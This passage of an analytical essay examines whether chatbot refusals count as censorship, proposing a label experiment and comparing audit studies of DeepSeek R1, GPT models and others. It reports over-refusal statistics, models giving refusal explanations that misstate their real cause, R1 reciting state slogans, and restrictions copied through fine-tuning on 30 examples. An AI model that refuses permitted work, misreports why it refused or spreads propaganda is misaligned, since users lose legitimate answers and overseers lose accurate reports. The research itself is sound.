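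This method avoids the artificial setting of a survey, but it measures users' patience more than whether they consider a refusal legitimate. In one result, users seemed *more* likely to continue after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent people repeating the refused request. These users had not accepted the restriction, and someone who leaves may think the company was entitled to refuse but want the answer from somewhere else.

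### The nearest thing to a test of the label

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same restriction on a language model and randomly labelled it censorship, content moderation, safety or harmlessness. The closest design is in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), in which 2,800 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Everyone used the same chatbot, but the banner above the chat varied. One group saw no banner, and a second read only that the chatbot was an AI. A third read a warning that it was sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users, and a fourth read the same warning with a description of the harm this can do.

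As the title indicates, the warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them. The researchers measured that influence by asking how far participants felt in the right and whether they meant to repair the relationship. A label on a restriction might similarly change people's opinion of a company but not their behaviour. The comparison is imperfect, because the warnings told people something about the chatbot that they might not have known.

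### An experiment that would isolate the name

An experiment could test the effect of the words alone by using the pamphlet that Claude declined to write. Every participant would read the same short exchange, in which a user in Australia asks an unnamed company's chatbot for a pamphlet criticising Thailand's king and the chatbot declines. They would also read that the company made the rule itself, without any government asking for it, to protect both people who might hand out such pamphlets and its own business in Thailand. Saying who made the rule would keep participants from inferring from the word "censorship" that a government was involved, and giving both motives would make it possible to argue for any of the four words.

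A final sentence would then vary at random between five groups.

| Group | Final sentence |
|---|---|
| Censorship | A news report described this as a case of AI censorship. |
| Content moderation | A news report described this as a case of AI content moderation. |
| Safety | A news report described this as a case of AI safety. |
| Harmlessness | A news report described this as a case of AI harmlessness. |
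| No name | A news report described this case. |

Attributing the word to a news report avoids puzzling readers, who would not expect a company to accuse itself of censorship. If "censorship" and "safety" produced different answers, comparing each with the group given no name would show whether one word lowered approval, the other raised it, or both.

Participants would first answer yes or no to the main question, whether the company had the right to set this restriction. The refusal experiments mostly covered satisfaction, frustration and helpfulness, which are easier to measure but provide little evidence about legitimacy. Participants would then rate the refusal's fairness from 1 to 7 and say whether the company should drop the rule. They would also say whether they thought a government had been involved, to show whether the label had overridden the facts they had read. Finally, they would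 choose between this company's chatbot and a rival's for a short writing task, so that the researchers could compare opinions with behaviour.

To test the rival claim that the words reflect people's views without changing them, the researchers would record each person's party and trust in AI companies at the start of the same study. After all the other questions, they would ask the group given none of the four words which one they would use. If party strongly predicted that choice and the assigned words had no effect, the rival claim would be right. If party strongly predicted the choice and the assigned words also had a strong effect, both claims would be right.

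### How many people it would need

The number of participants depends on how large a difference the researchers want to be able to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of two groups who answer "yes", the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5 per cent. The value 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. Suppose that half of the people who read "censorship" think the company had the right to set the rule. Mentioning freedom moved opinion by about 3 to 8 points in the countries where it had an effect, so that range is a sensible guide to how much a single word can change opinion.

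| Share answering "yes" after reading "safety" | Difference | People per group | Total for five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 3 points | About 4,350 | About 21,750 |
| 55% | 5 points | About 1,560 | About 7,800 |
| 58% | 8 points | About 605 | About 3,025 |

A five-point difference is a reasonable target. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch excluded 44 of their 1,800 American participants for failing an attention check, and at that rate researchers would have to recruit about 8,000 people to detect a difference of this size. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch paid each American £0.75 for a survey of about five minutes, so paying 8,000 participants the same amount would come to roughly £6,000 before the recruitment company's fees. An experiment the size of Nahar and colleagues', with about 120 people in each group, would be much too small, because with a single yes-or-no question it could reliably detect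 only differences of about 18 points or more.

These figures apply to one comparison, between "censorship" and "safety", which the researchers should name before collecting data. Five groups make ten possible pairs, and testing them all at the same significance threshold gives a good chance of finding a difference by luck.

It is harder to test whether a label works mainly by making people guess who was responsible. The researchers would tell only half of the participants who made the rule and why. If the two labels differed by five points among people who had to guess and not at all among those who knew the facts, detecting this would take about 3,130 people in each of four groups, or roughly 12,500 in all, for only two of the words. That is four times as many as a simple comparison of the same two words needs.

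### How to read the result

With 1,560 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 3.5 points either way. If the two groups gave identical answers, the researchers could rule out an effect as large as five points but not one of two. A two-point effect might still matter to a company that wants to keep the trust of a hundred million users.

Even a clear difference of five points would be small compared with the partisan gap in Appel and colleagues' survey, where Democrats and Republicans were 36 points apart in their use of the word "censorship". The two measures are not the same, but the comparison suggests that a label could affect judgements of legitimacy and still matter much less than the reader's politics.

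The answer would also depend on what the chatbot refused to do. People who know little about Thailand may have no firm opinion about the pamphlet, so the choice of word could sway them. If the chatbot had refused to explain how to make nerve gas, nearly everyone might support the company whatever word described the refusal, much as nearly everyone in Silber and colleagues' surveys already supported the speech. The researchers would therefore need to repeat the test with several refusals, including one on a subject that divides American voters.

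Participants in a five-minute survey would read a word like "censorship" only once, whereas many Americans have heard politicians describe moderation as censorship for years. If attitudes form slowly from such repetition, the survey would miss most of the effect. Researchers could come closer to measuring it by sending volunteers weekly news about AI for several months, with a different word in each group's version, and then asking about an AI system's refusal that none of the articles had mentioned.

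## What audits measure when they call a refusal censorship

Researchers audit a chatbot by putting many questions to a model that the public already uses and counting the answers that fall short. They then have to name what they counted, whereas researchers running a survey experiment choose the words and measure how people respond to them. To report a "censorship rate", auditors must decide which answers count as censorship, and that decision can make the rate several times higher or lower.

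### Counting every refusal

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* uses the broadest definition. Its introduction describes censorship as deliberate, but a footnote drops that condition because researchers can rarely tell whether anyone intended a restriction. The paper calls any explicit refusal on a political topic "hard censorship" and an answer that omits something important "soft censorship."

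The researchers asked 14 models from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia to "tell me about" 2,371 politicians, activists and other political figures. They used whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. A separate model compared every answer with the person's Wikipedia page and marked 3.3 per cent of the 156,486 answers as refusals and 8.8 per cent as descriptions that did not match the person.

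Some refusals were error messages or stock replies repeated word for word, which the researchers attribute to filters outside the model. The rest varied in wording and probably came from post-training. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. China's DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini, with its default filters on, refused more than any other Western model, most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. The study counts all of these refusals as hard censorship, though many readers would suspect political control in the Russian and Chinese cases and excessive caution in Google's.

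Admissions of ignorance also count as censorship. Given a misspelt name for Clara Petacci, Mussolini's mistress, the French model Mistral replied by mentioning the limits of its training data. The researchers accept that such refusals can be innocent, but suggest that declining instead of inventing an answer might show extra care towards certain figures. By that reasoning, a company that trained its model to admit ignorance would raise the model's censorship rate.

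To measure soft censorship, the researchers used agreement among the models as a proxy for what a complete answer would contain. If at least 80 per cent of the models that described a person mentioned, say, an accusation of war crimes, an answer without it counted as soft censorship. Claude and YandexGPT had high omission rates, but they also wrote shorter answers, and the researchers did not correct for length.

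They warn that a mostly Western panel may exaggerate omissions by other models. The threshold can also hide omissions. Suppose all 14 models describe a Chinese general and only the three Chinese ones leave out a massacre. The other 11 models, or 78.6 per cent, mention it, which just misses the threshold, so none of the three omissions counts. This may partly explain why the models reached the required agreement on accusations of crimes for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China.

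### Asking again without the dangerous part

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* tests seven models on 3,600 prompts and tries to exclude refusals made for safety reasons. Half of the prompts come from tweets that Twitter had removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. The other half come from a list of questions that are sensitive in China, which the researchers used a model to adapt for other countries.

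For each prompt, the researchers also extracted the topic and asked only whether the model could answer questions about it. If a model declines this question, they call the refusal censorship, because the question contains no harmful request.

| Model | Refused the original prompt | Refused the bland question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
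| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled version | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.4% | 7.0% |
| OLMo 7B | 19.1% | 1.9% |

If every refusal counts as censorship, the small Llama model ranks worst by far and DeepSeek's model ranks fifth. The two swap places if only refusals of the bland question count.

The published censorship rate for the small Llama model is 26.7 per cent, but the table gives 3.5 per cent. The difference arises because the model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to the bland question 87 per cent of the time, and the researchers left these out of the calculation. Refusals were 3.45 per cent of all replies, but 26.7 per cent of the 12.9 per cent that remained. The researchers conclude that this model actively applies censorship policies, but their results mainly show that it could not cope with the question.

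The bland question also misses some refusals that most people would call political. A model may answer questions about a king but refuse to criticise him. The study's written definition would probably cover Claude's refusal to write the pamphlet about Thailand's king, but its measurement would not count it if Claude would discuss the king in general.

### Restrictions that other models do not share

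*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) defines censorship by comparing models. If DeepSeek's R1 and a set of reference models all decline a request, such as one for instructions on hacking, the paper calls this "global censorship". If only R1 restricts its answer, the term is "local censorship". Censorship therefore includes ordinary safety refusals, and "local" marks the cases that need a special explanation.

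They first tried an existing list of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 per cent of them, and many turned out to be harmful requests that happened to involve China. The bland-question study drew half of its prompts from a version of this list, so some of the refusals in its first column probably had little to do with politics.

Naseh and colleagues then built their own list of questions. They took subjects from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. They removed any question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or a small Llama model flagged as unsafe, and kept those on which R1 restricted its answer. Of the 10,030 English questions left, R1 refused only 2.7 per cent. For the other 97.3 per cent it gave a stock answer favourable to China, for instance that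 Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. An audit that counted only refusals would have found about 270 of the 10,030 cases.

R1's censorship rate on this list of 10,030 questions is 100 per cent, but only because the researchers chose questions that it restricted. A second set, with 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, gives a better estimate. R1 restricted its answers to every question on 66 of those subjects. The lowest rate was two thirds, for questions on the Great Leap Forward. When the original list was translated, R1 restricted 99.6 per cent of the questions in Chinese, 81.3 per cent in Korean and 61.2 per cent in Farsi.

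All three reference models are American, so the method cannot detect a political restriction that American companies share. A researcher in Beijing could run the same procedure with Chinese reference models and find "local censorship" in ChatGPT.

DeepSeek also released distilled models, which are smaller models it trained on R1's answers. Each restricted at most 0.3 per cent of the 10,030 answers. The one built on Llama 70B restricted 0.15 per cent, yet it has the highest rate in the second column of the table above, at 11.8 per cent. The two studies used different questions and counted different things, but either figure could appear in a headline as the model's censorship rate.

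A low rate of restricted answers also does not mean that a model's answers are accurate. R1 1776, Perplexity's version of R1 retrained to remove Chinese censorship, gave no restricted answers to the 10,030 questions. Naseh and colleagues also found a way to make the original R1 reason before answering, and it then answered 97.9 per cent of the questions in full. When GPT-4.1 compared the two models' answers for factual accuracy, it preferred the original R1's in 58 per cent of cases.

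### One chatbot, three censorship rates

The published figures cannot show all three definitions at once, because the studies do not report which prompts each model refused. The table below therefore uses invented numbers. A chatbot receives 1,000 political questions, and at least one reference model also refuses the questions in the first three rows.

| What the invented chatbot did | Answers | Counts every refusal | Counts refusals of the bland question | Counts restrictions unique to this chatbot |
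|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to help plan an attack on a rally | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Declined to write leaflets against foreign rulers | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Declined to say where people can vote, or to discuss voting at all | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Declined to discuss a massacre by its home government in any form | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Recited official slogans about a disputed territory | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
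| Answered in full | 840 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **100** | **35** | **80** |
| **"Censorship rate"** | | **10%** | **3.5%** | **8%** |

The three definitions give the same result only for the 20 refusals to discuss the massacre. An auditor who added soft censorship to the first count would report 16 per cent if the slogans also left out facts that most other models mention.

The rates also respond to different changes. The company could cut the first rate from 10 to 6 per cent by letting the chatbot help plan attacks, which few people would regard as a gain for free expression. The third rate would fall from 8 to 2 per cent if the auditor added a reference model that recited the same slogans, although the chatbot's users would see no difference. The second rate does not count the slogans or the leaflets.

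### What the reasoning contains and the answer leaves out

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so auditors can compare the two. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from the same archive of deleted articles and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each as a social issue. For 12 topics (1.9 per cent) they got an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 (11.1 per cent) the reasoning mentioned key words from the topic but the answer contained none of them. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

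Naseh and colleagues found much more censorship than Qiu and colleagues did. Their high figures came from the full R1, while the distilled models they tested restricted almost nothing. Stricter moderation in the distilled models therefore cannot explain the difference, as Qiu and colleagues suggest it does. More likely, Naseh and colleagues had selected questions that R1 restricts. The two studies also measure censorship differently. A test that looks for missing key words does not flag a slogan about Taiwan, because the slogan contains the word "Taiwan".

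Qiu and colleagues also tried to estimate what R1 would have answered without interference. They gave its reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the expected answer. Words such as "transparency", "objective" and "suggestion" often appeared in the expected answers but not in the real ones. They interpret this as the suppression of critical analysis. But V3 received the reasoning with no instructions, and it may have written a review of it. "Objective", "suggestion" and "improve", another word on their list, are words one would expect in a review of a draft.

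The off-topic answers are better evidence because anyone can see that they do not address the question. They were mostly about criticism of the government or its leaders and explicit calls for collective action.

### The same refusals as "moderation"

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) also tested a DeepSeek model, but they count refusals and call what they found content moderation. Every two weeks, their system, AI Watchman, asks models to repeat text from 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. It covers GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot, which it tests in both English and Chinese. It also checks the pages with OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier that flags harmful text.

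Overall refusal rates in the summer of 2025 ranged from 1.2 per cent for GPT-5 to 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1. On subjects sensitive in China, DeepSeek refused 30.9 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 4.9 per cent and GPT-5 0.4 per cent. Most other researchers would call DeepSeek's figure a censorship rate. Dai and colleagues use the word mainly for "collateral censorship", in which a company blocks lawful speech to avoid being sued. In their example, GPT-5 declined to repeat the page on the Weinstein effect (the wave of sexual misconduct allegations that followed those against Harvey Weinstein) because it might be defamatory.

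Some refusals had no obvious connection to politics. About 70 per cent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, but more than 380 times the model repeated a page longer than one it had refused as too long. The moderation endpoint mostly flagged pages for violence, including ones about police dramas and the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and their daughter.

Repeating the test showed changes that no company had announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals of pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20 per cent, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill against distributing abortion pills. The increase on abortion came from only two pages. Models' responses also vary from one attempt to the next. When Dai and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to repeat the page on anti-abortion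 movements 100 times, it refused 75 times, although it had not refused the page in the regular checks. They conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased, but they can only speculate about why.

### Warnings in place of refusals

All of these measures miss answers that discuss the subject but tell the reader to be careful. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* examined such answers, using 200 books that people had formally asked American schools or libraries to remove and 200 comparable books with no such record. It calls the first group "restricted" rather than the more familiar "banned" because many of the requests failed.

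Six models were asked 17 questions about each book, such as whether a parent should let a 14-year-old read it. Only 30 of the 40,800 answers (0.07 per cent) were refusals. Cautionary language was far more common, appearing on average in 44.6 per cent of answers about restricted books and 33.3 per cent of answers about the other books. The gap ranged from 8.4 percentage points for Claude to 15.3 for Gemini, with the Chinese models in between.

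GPT-4o refused 1 of 3,400 questions about restricted books but 37.4 per cent of the political prompts described earlier. A refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the questions, and nobody should quote one as a general property of a model.

The warning gap probably overstates how far the models discourage readers. The researchers used an automatic count of phrases such as "mature content" and "explicit". The gap was largest, at 19 points, when they requested a neutral library note on why people had objected to the book. An accurate note would often contain these words because it reports what the objectors said. When the researchers asked directly about explicit scenes, the gap disappeared. But even a true warning can stigmatise a book if models attach it mainly to books that people have complained about. The 2021 Florida law on social media would have counted a platform's label on a post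 as censorship, whereas the three definitions in the worked example ignore warnings.

### The Oversight Board's comparison of governments

The Oversight Board compared how ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI treat different governments. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* also lists xAI among the companies. The Board asked seven questions in English from an internet address in Australia, through services hosted mainly in the United States. Some were requests for flyers or poems critical of a government or its leader.

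In the Oversight Board's *Prompt Refusal Rates By Model, Material Production Prompts Only* (2026), models refused 14 per cent of the requests for flyers and poems for places where people can criticise the authorities freely, such as Chile, Japan and Taiwan. They refused 34 per cent for places that restrict and punish this criticism, such as Cambodia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The models consistently refused more often for the restrictive group.

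This design has an advantage over a simple count because some models are reluctant to write any political flyer, which may account for the 14 per cent. The Board therefore bases its case on the difference of 20 percentage points. When it asked models whether people should support a government or protest against it, the two refusal rates were similar, but the models that answered were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often because of the danger.

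That advice points to a weakness in the comparison. In countries that punish criticism, a flyer can get somebody arrested, so a model that refused only requests that could endanger people would produce the same kind of gap as one that had absorbed a government's censorship. The Board could partly distinguish these explanations by reporting results for poems and flyers separately, since a poem read privately in Australia endangers nobody.

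The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* describes the Board as an independent body funded by Meta. Meta competes with the other companies in the test, so readers have some reason to check how Meta's models did in the Board's published chart. The funding is less likely to explain the overall gap, because the Board gave every model the same requests. The Associated Press was still seeking responses from several AI companies when it published its story on 16 July 2026.

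News outlets then described the result in different terms. ABC News warned in its headline that chatbots might spread government restrictions on speech. Fortune ran the same agency story, Tang's *Meta Oversight Board study* (2026), under a headline suggesting that chatbots may be "the most perfect propaganda machine ever invented". Propaganda spreads a message, so Fortune's headline fits R1's slogans about Taiwan better than it fits a chatbot's refusal to write a flyer.

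Calvert calls the Board's finding censorship and contrasts it with a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed the same month. The commission fears that companies train models to slip ideological distortions into factual answers, a concern Calvert considers speculative. A refusal rate could not settle that disagreement, because a model that never refuses can still distort every answer.

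### Why a count cannot reveal a motive

A refusal can look the same to the user whether a government ordered it, the developer feared a lawsuit or wanted to protect people, or the model learned it from its training data without anyone deciding that it should. Counting many such refusals does not identify their causes.

The Oversight Board warns that models' explanations for refusing a request are not reliable accounts of what caused the refusal. It found that some models cited a policy against criticising named leaders when asked for a flyer about Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, but wrote the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro's refusal cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia.

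Disclosed policies are better evidence of motive. When a regulator publishes a rule that models must refuse certain questions, as China's has, the motive for those refusals is fairly clear. The Board wants all AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models, and to tell users which law or policy led to a refusal. Auditors could then compare refusals with the published rules. A refusal that no published rule explains would suggest an accident of training or a rule the company kept secret.

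A company that trains a model on text from another company's model could copy that model's restrictions without deciding to. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's restricted answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples on other subjects, and the resulting model gave restricted answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Ignorance does not explain R1's own restrictions, because once R1 was made to reason, it could answer nearly all of the 10,030 questions it had restricted.

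Comparing a model's answers across languages is easier, since it needs no access to the training data. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* cites earlier research in which Western models avoided subjects banned in China when users wrote in simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not in the traditional script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. An American company has no obvious reason to write a rule for only one script, so censored training text is the more plausible explanation. American university researchers found a similar pattern in a study published in *Nature* in May 2026. According to ABC News, ChatGPT replied in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

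The same comparison is harder to interpret for a Chinese or Russian company. GigaChat's high refusal rate in Russian could come from a rule written for users at home, from training on Russian text that the state had already censored, or from both. The timing of a change can help distinguish these causes. If refusals on one subject rise within days of a new law and the company has not changed its training data, the change is more likely to be deliberate than accidental. Dai and colleagues recorded when refusals changed, but only the company knows what else it changed that week.
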